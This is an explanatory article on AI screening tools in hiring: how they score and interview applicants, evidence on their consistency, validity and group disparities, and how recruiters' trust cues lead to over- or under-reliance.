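# Signalling the reliability of AI selection tools: trust and over-reliance in hiring

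## What does it mean to rely on an AI selection tool?

An AI selection tool is software that scores, ranks, summarises or interviews job applicants. Some tools only make recommendations to a recruiter or hiring manager, who then decides, while others reject or advance applicants automatically. Employers use them mainly for jobs that attract more applications than staff can read. The people who work with these tools can seldom check them directly, because vendors disclose little about how their tools produce scores and employers never find out how the applicants they rejected would have done in the job. Recruiters therefore rely on signs they can see, such as an accuracy figure, a certification label, an explanation next to the score or a confidently worded summary. These signs can lead a recruiter to follow a poor tool too readily or ignore a good one, and applicants bear much of the harm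 in both cases.

### From application form to decision

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers for a report on automated recruitment published in March 2026. Its *Key findings* describe a company's annual graduate trainee scheme that received around 10,000 applications for 100 roles.

The form may begin with yes/no questions, known in the trade as "kill questions", about matters such as the right to work in the UK. A fixed rule rejects anyone who answers "no", without assessing the person. Next the software parses the CV, sorting the text into fields such as degrees, past employers and skills. A model then produces a number, usually called a match score or fit score, by comparing those fields with the job description or by marking the graduate's written answers or performance in a game-like test. The ICO's *Meaningful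 human involvement* explains that fit scores depend on weights the recruiter has set for traits such as adaptability.

Recruiters who use an AI selection tool see graduates on a dashboard. In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tried two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and reported its findings in *Humanless Resources?* Both platforms gave each applicant a match score and a short AI-written summary, and Talenteria had a "Reject" folder for people whose score fell below the recruiter's threshold. Recruiters could still open the CV, but they could not see how the software had used it to produce the score. Applicants cannot see any of how their applications are weighed.

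Whether anyone reads an applicant's CV depends a good deal on the score. An applicant below the threshold may be rejected before any recruiter has looked, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). Even when a person confirms the rejection, they may barely review the application. In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager sees every applicant's answers alongside a red, amber or green rating. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice reads the greens, looks at some ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them, which the ICO counts as an automated decision. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to believed that their tools only supported decisions. *Algorithmic Hiring in Practice* (Li, Lassiter and colleagues, 2021) describes similar habits in interviews conducted in 2020 with 15 recruiters and HR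 professionals. One considered candidates in order of their predicted score, and another noted that the bottom tier rarely got a review.

If the graduate gets through, the next stage may be an AI interview, in which a synthetic interviewer asks set questions and software scores the answers. On Talenteria, the recruiter receives the recording, a transcript and the score. A hiring manager meets candidates only after this stage, and chooses among the few who are left. The graduate may never learn the outcome. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reported that, in a survey of Irish jobseekers, 39% of those who had done an AI interview never heard back.

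Estimates of how widely AI is used in hiring vary, and most come from organisations with something to sell. The newest are from Greenhouse, a hiring platform, which surveyed 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the US, the UK, Germany, Australia and Ireland. According to the Irish Times, 41% already use AI interviews, and the figure may reach 63% next year. Greenhouse's chief executive concluded from the results that every applicant should get a voice interview with AI. Hirevue, which sells AI interviews and assessments, reports in its *2026 Global AI in Hiring Report* (2026) that 77% of HR leaders use AI weekly or daily. SHRM, the US professional body for HR staff, reported much lower figures in December 2025, with 39% of respondents using AI somewhere in their HR function and 27% using it in recruiting. SHRM sells AI courses to its members, so it has no obvious reason to understate adoption.

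These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Hirevue's covers people who use any AI at work, including for writing job adverts, while SHRM's covers organisations that have brought it into a given function. Among SHRM's respondents, 60% of employers with at least 5,000 staff had AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100. Since big employers attract many of the applications, a jobseeker is probably more likely to meet a selection tool than the 27% figure suggests.

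### Three properties of a reliable tool

A tool is reliable if people can depend on its outputs for a stated use. Psychologists use the word more narrowly to mean consistency, where the same applicant gets the same score when assessed again. Privacy International submitted one CV to ten identical adverts for a legal officer on Talenteria and got scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. If applicants needed a 6 to get an interview, the same CV could be either accepted or rejected.

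Validity is how well a score predicts or measures what the employer uses it for. Suppose a retailer scores its applicants for sales jobs, hires some of them, and a year later compares their scores with how much each has sold. If the higher scorers sold more, the score has some validity for sales work, though it may have none for warehouse work.

Accuracy is the share of a tool's recommendations that are correct by a stated standard. Suppose a tool recommends "interview" or "reject" for each of 100 applicants. Experienced recruiters then read the same files without seeing the tool's output, and they agree with it on 80. The tool is 80% accurate measured against the recruiters' judgments, though they may be wrong about who would do the job well.

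A tool can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, software that scored CVs by length would be perfectly consistent but probably useless. Accuracy is the easiest of the three to misread because it depends on the proportion of applicants who are suitable. If five in a hundred are suitable, a tool that rejects everyone is 95% accurate.

### Believing, trusting and following

Reliability is a fact about a tool and the job it does. Perceived trustworthiness is how dependable and well-intentioned a person believes the tool to be. People infer reliability from observable signs, called trust cues, and their beliefs can be badly wrong. For example, if a vendor swaps in a worse model overnight, the tool becomes less reliable but the recruiter's opinion of it doesn't change.

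Trust is an attitude that goes a step beyond belief. It is a willingness to depend on the tool when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the tool's output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice and argues that measures of trust are a poor substitute for measures of reliance. A person can think highly of a system without having examined its advice, or may have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

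Recruiters often rely on a selection tool whether or not they trust it. Someone with 400 applications and one afternoon will sort them by score because there isn't time to read them all. The applications at the bottom then go unread, so the recruiter has relied on the tool's assessment of those candidates without ever deciding to. Hirevue's survey is consistent with this, since only 41% of respondents trusted AI systems while 77% used AI at least weekly. But those figures cover the whole sample and every kind of AI, so we can't tell from them whether the same people distrust a selection tool and still follow it. People can also use a tool without relying on it. One technical recruiter told Li and colleagues that they opened AI search tools every day but searched by hand inside them to get round the AI's suggestions.

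*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) reports an experiment with 694 French professionals who take part in hiring. They saw an advert for an HR manager and two CVs, one of them clearly the better match. Some also got a recommendation from the head of a recruitment agency, some got one from an algorithm, and a control group got none. Half of the recommendations favoured the wrong candidate. Participants trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. Yet when the advice was wrong, 55.4% of those advised by the algorithm ranked the unsuitable candidate first, compared with 40% of those advised by the human and 35.8% of the control group.

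Participants rated their trust in the algorithm at around 6.5 out of 9 on average, and the rating barely depended on whether its advice was right. It was about 6.6 among people who had received a right recommendation and 6.5 among people who had received a wrong one, a difference well within chance. An employer who had asked these recruiters how far they trusted the tool would have learned almost nothing about whether it was misleading them.

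### Following right and wrong advice

Over-reliance means following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. Both terms describe what happened in a given case, while automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that may explain it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it against other information, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human judgement even where the algorithm does better. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy. A recruiter who reads the whole file carefully and still accepts a bad recommendation has over-relied without showing automation bias, so a reminder to check would not have helped. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are similarly cautious about their own result, because their participants may have weighed the advice and supposed that the algorithm had picked up something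 they had missed.

Reliance is appropriate when a person follows the tool where it is right and overrides it where it is wrong. For example, a tool might make 100 yes/no recommendations, 80 of them right, and a recruiter might follow 72 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones.

| | Recruiter follows | Recruiter overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool is right** | 72 (appropriate reliance) | 8 (under-reliance) | 80 |
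| **Tool is wrong** | 14 (over-reliance) | 6 (appropriate override) | 20 |

The recruiter follows 14 of the tool's 20 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of 70%, and overrides 8 of its 80 correct ones, an under-reliance rate of 10%. Because each decision is a yes or no, overriding a wrong recommendation gives the right answer. The recruiter and tool together are therefore right 72 + 6 = 78 times, compared with 80 for the tool alone.

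This recruiter could partly tell good advice from bad, following 90% of the right advice and only 70% of the wrong. The recruiter's decisions were still worse than the tool's advice alone, because 6 of the 14 overrides corrected a mistake and 8 introduced one. A recruiter improves on a tool only if more than half of the overrides are corrections.

It is tempting to treat this as a matter of too much trust or too little. Suppose, though, that a recruiter follows a share *p* of all recommendations with no regard to whether they are right. Joint accuracy is then 0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*), which comes to 0.2 + 0.6*p*. It rises steadily with *p* and stops at 80%, when the recruiter follows everything and might as well not be there. No general level of trust, high or low, gets such a recruiter past the tool. Some other recruiters with the same tool show what does:

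| Recruiter | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 72 | 14 | 70% | 10% | 78% |
| Follows everything | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Warier of all advice | 60 | 10 | 50% | 25% | 70% |
| 14 overrides, better aimed | 76 | 10 | 50% | 5% | 86% |

The last two recruiters have the same rate of over-reliance, but their results are 16 points apart. A stern warning about AI errors might well make a recruiter behave like the warier of the two. Anyone who measured only over-reliance would call the warning a success, even though it led to eight fewer correct decisions in every hundred. Recruiters need to get better at telling right advice from wrong, and a cue that only raises or lowers their trust in all advice does not help them do that. Joint accuracy is also limited as a measure because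 it weighs all mistakes equally, and a suitable applicant who is rejected may not consider them equal.

The two-by-two table also does not distinguish people who follow a tool from people who happen to agree with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises this objection to studies that only count how often people accept advice. In the French experiment, the table would put over-reliance on the algorithm at 55.4%, but 35.8% of recruiters chose the unsuitable candidate with no advice, so the algorithm accounts for only about 20 percentage points.

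Many researchers measure the difference by having people decide once alone and again after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is right, but not both. A person whose first answer was right can keep it or give it up for wrong advice, and a person whose first answer was wrong can switch to the right advice or refuse it. Under this scheme, only giving up a right answer counts as over-reliance. Suppose that the recruiter in the worked example had at first agreed with 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations and disagreed with the other 10, but then gave way in 4 of those. The table's figure for over-reliance is 70% because it counts all 14 wrong recommendations that the recruiter followed. The stricter scheme gives 40%, because the recruiter gave up a right answer in 4 of the 10 cases that began with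 one.

The stricter two-step method differs from ordinary hiring, where a recruiter at a dashboard usually sees the score before forming any view of the applicant. Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and 20 of them used this kind of procedure. Participants in 20 of the 22 were lay people or crowd workers with no particular expertise in the decisions they were making.

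## How reliable are AI selection tools in practice?

Nobody can tell whether a recruiter has over-relied on a tool without knowing which of its recommendations were wrong. Experimenters know this because they choose the CVs, but employers and vendors mostly don't, which limits what a trust cue can honestly convey. An honest cue would have to show how closely a tool's scores agree when it assesses the same applicant twice, what the scores predict and for which jobs, how selection rates differ between groups, and which version of the software the figures apply to. Consistency is the easiest of these to check, because the tester doesn't need to know how anyone performs at work.

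### How consistency limits validity

To measure consistency, a tester uses the tool to score the same applicants twice, starting from scratch each time, and compares the two sets of scores. The result is usually a coefficient between 0 and 1, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between applicants rather than chance differences between runs. A coefficient of 0.64 means that 36% of the variation is due to chance.

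Noise puts a ceiling on validity. Classical test theory, the standard model of measurement in psychology, treats each score as a stable part plus a random error. The error widens the spread of the scores but has no connection with how well people do the job, so it dilutes the correlation between the two. Error in the measure of job performance, such as a manager's rating, has the same effect. The result is a simple formula:

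observed correlation = true correlation × √(consistency of scores × consistency of ratings)

The true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two consistencies. If the tool's consistency is 0.64 and that of the managers' ratings is 0.50, an employer could expect to see a correlation of at most √0.32, or about 0.57, even if the stable part of the score tracked performance perfectly. Making the tool perfectly consistent would raise this limit only to 0.71, because the ratings would still be noisy. A vendor who reports a correlation of 0.8 with ratings like these has made a mistake, had a lucky sample or adjusted the figure to remove the effect of the noise.

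### The same CV, scored again

Privacy International's tests, published in July 2026, are the most direct public check of commercial tools. Its *Technical Annex* (2026) describes how two staff members wrote plain CVs, one for a legal officer's job and one for a technologist's. On both Manatal and Talenteria, the testers submitted each CV once to each of ten identical adverts and then ten times to a single advert. They also submitted a ChatGPT-written version of each CV to the ten adverts. This made 120 applications, before a further round with customised settings.

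As the previous section described, the legal officer's scores on Talenteria fell on both sides of a plausible cut-off. The technologist's ranged from 1.9 to 3.3 out of 10. Manatal gave eight of the ten technologist applications the same score, 28%, but it scored one ChatGPT-written CV at both 55% and 78% in identical submissions. When the testers added a language requirement to the legal officer's job on Manatal, the match score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV didn't mention any languages. Talenteria's automatic filter was also inconsistent. With the threshold set at 6, it should have sent every technologist application to the "Reject" folder. It sent only two, both with a score of 2.83, and left out others with the same score.

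Both platforms gave higher scores to the CVs that ChatGPT had written. On Talenteria, the technologist's ChatGPT CV scored 4.4 or 4.57, higher than the human-written version ever scored, even though the ChatGPT CV had placeholder text in place of a degree. The testers had pasted the whole advert into ChatGPT, so the CV echoed its wording. Privacy International suggests keyword matching as a possible cause, but the test cannot distinguish that from a preference for AI prose. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) provides other evidence of such a preference. It reports that language models used as screeners favoured CVs they had generated themselves over equivalent human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for content quality.

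These tests involved two people, two jobs and free trial accounts. Talenteria replied that it had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and changed its scoring logic, and Manatal described its AI features as a beta version. The tests show that a score can change enough to alter an applicant's outcome. They cannot be used to calculate a consistency coefficient, which requires many applicants for the same job. A change of 1.7 points matters a great deal if applicants' scores are within a point of each other, and much less if they are spread from 1 to 10.

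Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, calculated reliability coefficients for 13 versions of eight free chatbots available in mid-2025. He submitted three fictitious CVs, under many different names, three times each in fresh chats. Ten of the 13 versions had a coefficient of 0.75 or above. The fast version of Grok had the lowest, at 0.08, which with the managers' ratings above would cap validity at about 0.2. Its scores hardly changed when it rated the same CV again, but it gave nearly everyone a similar high score, so most of the little variation was noise. The slow version of Gemini varied more than any other chatbot in its ratings of the weakest CV, but its coefficient was above 0.90 because it scored the three CVs so far apart. Rescoring only one CV would therefore have made Grok look more reliable than Gemini.

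Webster's coefficients probably overstate the chatbots' reliability, because his CVs ranged from strong to plainly unsuitable. Applicants who have already passed a basic filter are more alike, so the same amount of noise would reorder more of them. Human recruiters aren't perfectly consistent either. Three experienced recruiters who rated Webster's CVs ranked them in the same order but gave them different scores.

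Rescoring an identical file is also an easy test. A dependable tool should give equally good applicants similar scores even though they will describe themselves differently. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and rewrote each CV in four ways without changing the facts. They padded it, turned its bullet points into paragraphs, polished the prose, or imitated the damage that file conversion does to a layout. Six small open models then scored every version separately. Rewriting changed the outcome of 28.5% to 45.6% of the comparisons between two candidates, depending on the model and the prompt.

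That range somewhat overstates the harm, because it counts moves into and out of a tie, and some of the pairs were equally qualified by design. The models are also far weaker than those now on the market. Still, the best of them put the stronger candidate ahead 78% of the time but changed its result in 30% of comparisons, so a tool with a respectable validity figure can still be very unstable. Two simple keyword-matching methods changed only 4% to 5% of their results, partly because the rewrites kept the key phrases, but they put the stronger candidate ahead less than half the time.

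Reliability also depends on how the employer sets up the tool. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four language models on 210 CVs and found that when a model had to choose between two CVs, its choice depended on which one came first. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass/fail verdicts did. In *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), three OpenAI models reached different final verdicts on 39% of CVs. Talenteria told Privacy International that it releases a new version about once a month, sometimes with a new model or new scoring logic. A consistency figure may therefore be out of date within months, and different versions may assess two applicants for the same job.

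### Finding the better-qualified applicant

A tool that scores applicants consistently may still prefer the wrong people. Researchers can test for this without waiting to see who does well at work by creating pairs of CVs in which one applicant is deliberately made better qualified. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with 186 real job adverts. For each advert, they generated a CV that met exactly the required qualifications, then either removed one to three of those qualifications or added one to three from the advert's "preferred" list. A valid screener should always choose the CV with more qualifications. The models could also decline to choose, which counted as an error when one CV was better.

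| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |

The figures are the share of correct choices, and each range covers CVs written by two different models. Larger and newer models did better, so the current generation probably makes fewer of these mistakes. Most errors were refusals to choose, which do less damage than picking the weaker applicant if a person then checks both CVs. Results were on average nine percentage points worse on real CVs that people had posted online.

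When two applicants were equally qualified, most models still picked one of them in more than 10% of cases. Some cited "better formatting" as the reason, although the CVs were formatted similarly. A recruiter who sees only a ranking cannot tell an arbitrary choice like this from a real difference in qualifications.

In a simpler test, Webster checked whether chatbots could tell a relevant career from an irrelevant one. For a job in human resources, the fast version of ChatGPT gave an HR manager's CV 83, a call-centre team manager's 61 and a finance manager's 24. Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Webster points out that Grok had also shown little racial or gender bias in his other tests, which an employer might have mistaken for fairness even though the chatbot was barely assessing the candidates.

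All these tests measure whether a model can match a CV to an advert, which is part of validity. A tool that fails at this is unlikely to be much use. But a model could pass every test and still predict job performance poorly, because adverts and CVs are imperfect descriptions of jobs and people.

### AI interviews

An interview can reveal things a CV leaves out, and the evidence for AI interviews is on the whole more favourable than the evidence for CV scoring. But when Privacy International's testers gave the same scripted answers in 16 of Talenteria's video interviews, the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0 out of 10. The conversations were not quite identical, because the synthetic interviewer generated different follow-up questions each time and sometimes stalled or repeated itself. The spread may come partly from the interviewing and partly from the scoring, though the distinction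 makes little difference to the applicant.

Other work has found better consistency. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) cites studies from 2016 and 2022 in which software scored video interviews about as consistently as human raters. In the paper's own research, an independent developer read 60 transcripts of AI interviews, judged whether each candidate had shown any skill in three technologies, and agreed with the AI on 96.1% of the judgments. Detecting any skill at all is easier than deciding which of two competent programmers is better.

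The paper's main contribution is a pair of field experiments at micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the four authors are affiliated. Its AI interviewer questions applicants for 30 to 40 minutes and gives recruiters a rating for each skill. For a junior front-end engineering job, the researchers randomly assigned 34,493 applicants to one of two procedures. In the first, a recruiter chose 35 finalists from CVs and a keyword-based match score. In the second, the platform also invited applicants to an AI interview, and the recruiter saw the resulting reports. Hiring managers then interviewed the finalists without knowing which procedure each had gone through. They passed 54% of the finalists from the AI-interview procedure and 34% of those from CV screening.

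That is 19 out of 35 people against 12 out of 35. If the two procedures were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time (p = 0.149). After the researchers adjusted for differences between the finalists, such as age and CV score, the estimated gap grew from 20 to 26 percentage points and the p-value fell to 0.031. The result is fragile because its statistical significance depends on that adjustment. The cause of the gap is also uncertain. Only a quarter of the invited applicants completed the interview, and 22% of those who did had a new job five months later, compared with 16% of those who didn't. The interview may have worked partly by discouraging people who weren't looking very hard.

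The other experiment avoids that difficulty. It covered 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs, all of whom had completed the AI interview, and randomised only whether the recruiter saw the report. Finalists passed the blind interview 46% of the time when the recruiter had seen the report and 29% when the recruiter had not (p = 0.034, with 140 finalists). Recruiters with the report chose people with weaker CV scores and stronger interview ratings. This experiment is the better evidence that AI interviews add useful information, but it compared them with a match score that bunched near its maximum and barely distinguished the leading candidates.

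Aka and colleagues think their estimates are near the upper end of what an AI interview can achieve, because junior applicants' CVs contain so little information. Using the platform's past records, they tested how well a statistical model could identify the candidates who went on to pass the final interview. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random candidate who passed above a random one who failed. Adding the AI ratings raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates, but only from 0.78 to 0.86 for the rest. They have no data on job performance.

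A much larger experiment, described in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), comes closer to that. The recruitment company PSG Global Solutions randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer or an AI voice agent. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that, across the 53,660 applications in the main comparison, AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 18% more staying at least a month. If both 18% figures are per applicant, as seems likely, people hired after AI interviews were no more likely to leave early than those hired after human interviews, so the company hired more people without an obvious loss of quality. Transcripts showed that the AI interviews were more structured and consistent, which Jabarian and Henkel associate with collecting more information relevant to hiring.

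The experiment was limited to one company and one family of jobs, with a time frame of only a month. More importantly for selection tools, human recruiters made the final decision in every case, according to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*. The experiment therefore supports using AI to conduct interviews much more strongly than letting AI score them.

### Four million applications to one vendor's tool

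Tests on a few CVs cannot show how a tool treats different groups, or what happens to people it assesses repeatedly. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The records came from pymetrics, a vendor that assesses job applicants using online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommended applicants who played the games similarly to those employees. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended, and employers typically rejected those.

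US regulators look for "adverse impact", which means that one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all the data, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. Those positions attracted 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people. A vendor's fairness ratio for all its clients combined can therefore mislead even when it is accurate. Adverse impact may be more common than these figures suggest, because most applicants didn't state their race and the researchers left out positions with too few who did.

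Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*, the researchers' own summary, claims that such tools "increase racial bias". The paper it summarises doesn't establish an increase, because it has no data on how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants for the same jobs.

The researchers also measured how often the tool rejected people for every position they applied to. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. The researchers used a more careful baseline, calculated from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. By contrast, when the researchers reanalysed an earlier study that had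 sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, rejections were about as scattered as expected by chance.

Part of the explanation is that pymetrics stored applicants' results and reused them for 330 days, and the same results put through the same model always gave the same score. Some employers also shared a model. One bad day with the games could therefore count against an applicant at several employers, whereas a tool with noisy scores would have given them another chance. However, when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them.

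Bommasani and colleagues could not tell whether the repeated rejections were mistakes, because they had no measure of how suitable anyone was. If some applicants really are weaker, good recruiters working independently would also tend to reject the same people. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine three objections to using one algorithm across a whole field and caution against condemning it by a quick analogy with farmers who plant a single crop. Bommasani and colleagues also studied only one vendor's games, which may differ a good deal from CV scoring. The racial disparities are grounds for an investigation even without knowing who was suitable, but they don't by themselves prove unlawful discrimination.

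### Why accuracy is hard to establish

None of this research measures how often a tool is right about who will do the job well, which is the figure a recruiter would most like to have. Employers observe performance only for the people they hire, so their records don't show when a tool has rejected someone who would have been excellent.

The missing outcomes also distort what employers can learn from the people they did hire. Suppose that a good tool's scores have a true correlation of 0.50 with job performance. An employer hires the 40 highest-scoring of 400 applicants and, a year later, compares their scores with managers' ratings. If the ratings have a consistency of 0.50, noise alone reduces the correlation to 0.35. The 40 scores also differ little because all of them are high, which lowers the expected correlation to about 0.15 if applicants' scores are normally distributed. In a group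 of 40, a correlation of that size is indistinguishable from zero, so the employer could easily conclude that the tool was worthless. Statisticians can correct for both effects, but the corrections rest on assumptions about the people nobody hired, and vendors can choose assumptions that favour their tools.

Most evaluations measure something easier to observe than job performance. Castleman and colleagues note that other researchers have compared language models with human ratings or past hiring decisions, and that both the ratings and the decisions contain the mistakes and biases of the people who made them. The pymetrics models learned to recognise current employees, who may not be the best people for the job. Even the micro1 experiments measured success by whether candidates impressed a hiring manager in another interview.

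Randomised experiments avoid part of the problem. Researchers can compare the people chosen under two procedures and show that one selects better than the other, without knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed. They still can't count the good applicants a tool rejects. To do that, an employer would have to hire some of the applicants the tool rejected and see how they performed.

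## Which cues lead people to think a tool is reliable?

Few employers can measure how reliable a tool is, so people infer it from trust cues. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes this process step by step in its Trustworthiness Assessment Model. The model is a theory rather than an experimental result, and it covers all kinds of AI systems. In hiring, it is mainly useful for distinguishing the ways a recruiter can misjudge a selection tool.

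### Judging a quality nobody can see

The model builds on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model of the 1950s, which describes how people judge things they cannot observe directly. For example, people cannot see how extraverted a stranger is, so they judge from visible cues, such as how much the stranger talks or how bright their clothes are. In Brunswik's model, these cues act as a lens between the observer and the hidden quality. Each cue has some correlation with the quality and some influence on the observer's judgement, and the judgement is accurate when the cues that influence it most are also the ones that correlate most strongly with the quality. If talkative people tend to be extraverted but colourful dressers don't, an observer who judges by clothes will often be wrong.

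Psychologists later turned this into an equation. Leaving out a term for whatever the observer picks up beyond the measured cues, it is:

correlation between judgement and truth = predictability × matching × steadiness

Predictability is how well the cues could predict the hidden quality if someone weighted them optimally. Matching is how closely the observer's weighting resembles the optimal one, and steadiness is how consistently observers apply their own weighting from case to case. If the three values were 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8, recruiters' opinions of selection tools would correlate with the tools' actual quality at only 0.24 (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8). Perfect matching and steadiness would raise the correlation only to 0.6, because the cues don't contain enough information to predict quality any better. The equation is only a guide, since Schlicker and colleagues suspect that people combine cues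 in more complicated ways.

In the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, a system's actual trustworthiness is hidden, and its perceived trustworthiness is what an observer concludes about it. Actual trustworthiness depends partly on facts about the tool and partly on what the person needs from it. A tool that wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in ten may be good enough for an employer with far more good applicants than jobs, but not for a hospital with three applicants for a surgeon's post. People look for cues that bear on their own standards, weigh them and form a view, usually with some doubt remaining. If the view is favourable enough, they become willing to depend on the tool, though some people need less evidence than others. Whether they then act on its output also depends on what they stand to lose.

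### One tool, four ways to misjudge it

A judgement is accurate only if relevant cues exist, those cues are available, and the person detects them and weights them properly. Schlicker and colleagues take these four conditions from a theory of how people judge one another's personalities. Suppose a hotel chain uses a mediocre tool to score applicants for reception jobs. When the tool scores the same applicant twice, the results often differ by a whole point out of ten, enough to move many people across the cut-off.

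At the sales demonstration, the chain's recruiter sees a polished dashboard and a list of famous clients. A vendor with a poor tool could show both, so they are weak evidence of how well this tool scores receptionists.

A rescoring test would expose the problem. The vendor has run one but has not shared the results, so even a careful recruiter cannot use this highly relevant cue.

Suppose instead that the vendor publishes the results in a document, with a small link to it at the bottom of the dashboard. The recruiter has 400 applications to deal with and never notices the link. The cue is now relevant and available, but the recruiter has not detected it.

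Finally, suppose the recruiter does read the document, but also remembers two excellent receptionists to whom the tool gave high scores, and decides that this experience counts for more than a test on 2,000 applicants. This failure of weighting is probably common. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which a few personal experiences with a system influenced lay people more than the results of large-scale testing did. They also cite evidence that an error damages people's opinion of a system more if it comes early.

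Each failure needs a different remedy. Training might help recruiters detect and weight cues better, but it can't give them a test result that the vendor has withheld. A recruiter may use every available cue sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Schlicker and colleagues call this kind of assessment justified but not accurate, and caution against blaming the user for it.

### When one person's judgement becomes another's cue

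Recruiters seldom judge a tool from scratch. Several people have already assessed it by the time a recruiter first logs in, and each assessment provides cues for the next person. Schlicker and colleagues call this the trustworthiness propagation process. They distinguish primary cues, which come directly from the system, from secondary cues, which come from someone else's assessment of it.

In the hotel chain's case, the vendor's engineers might first find that the new version agrees with past hiring decisions more often than the old one. The marketing department puts the improvement in a brochure. An auditor compares the selection rates of men and women, finds no significant gap and awards a seal. The HR director sees both, works out that the tool will save two salaries, and approves it. Nobody has lied, but the recruiter takes the director's approval as a sign that the tool picks good receptionists,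 which nobody has tested.

People who pass on a secondary cue have judged the tool by their own standards and report only their verdict. These cues are still useful, because most people lack the time or expertise to read a system's documentation. But they can be mistaken, deliberately false (Schlicker and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's fraudulent emissions data) or incomplete. Even an accurate cue can mislead. For example, an auditor could truthfully have certified that pymetrics met the four-fifths threshold across all its clients combined, and an employer whose own positions had an adverse impact would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

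Secondary cues can also look like more evidence than they are. If the brochure, the auditor's summary and the director's email all repeat a single test by the vendor, a recruiter who sees all three still has only one piece of evidence. Cues can go out of date too, so Schlicker and colleagues suggest putting an expiry date on performance figures.

### How much different cues reveal

A good way to judge a cue is to ask how often poor tools would display it too. Suppose half the tools on the market are good, and 90% of the good ones and 80% of the poor ones have a polished dashboard. Seeing one raises the chance that a tool is good from 50% to only 53%. If 80% of good tools but only 20% of poor ones would pass an independent rescoring test, a pass raises the chance from 50% to 80%.

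The table applies this test to the cues recruiters are most likely to see, starting with the most informative. The order is rough, because a careless audit may be less informative than a well-known vendor's name.

| Cue | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test results and observed errors | How the tool performs, if the test covered similar jobs and the current version | A few memorable cases can outweigh a large test |
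| Certification and audits | Whether the tool met the auditor's standard | The standard may concern fairness or data security, not the quality of the scores |
| Human review | That somebody has a chance to catch mistakes | The reviewer may only glance at the file |
| Polished reasons | Which facts the tool mentions, so that the recruiter can check them | Software can write fluent reasons for a bad score |
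| Brand | That the vendor has a reputation to lose | Popularity may come from marketing or from other products |
| Names such as "AI" or "algorithm" | Roughly what kind of software it is | Vendors choose the name |
| Numerical precision | Very little | Decimal places suggest an exactness the score may lack |
| Human-like avatar | Nothing about the scoring | Any vendor can add one |

Precise scores can still be unreliable. Talenteria reported scores to hundredths of a point, but even the whole number could change when the same CV was resubmitted.

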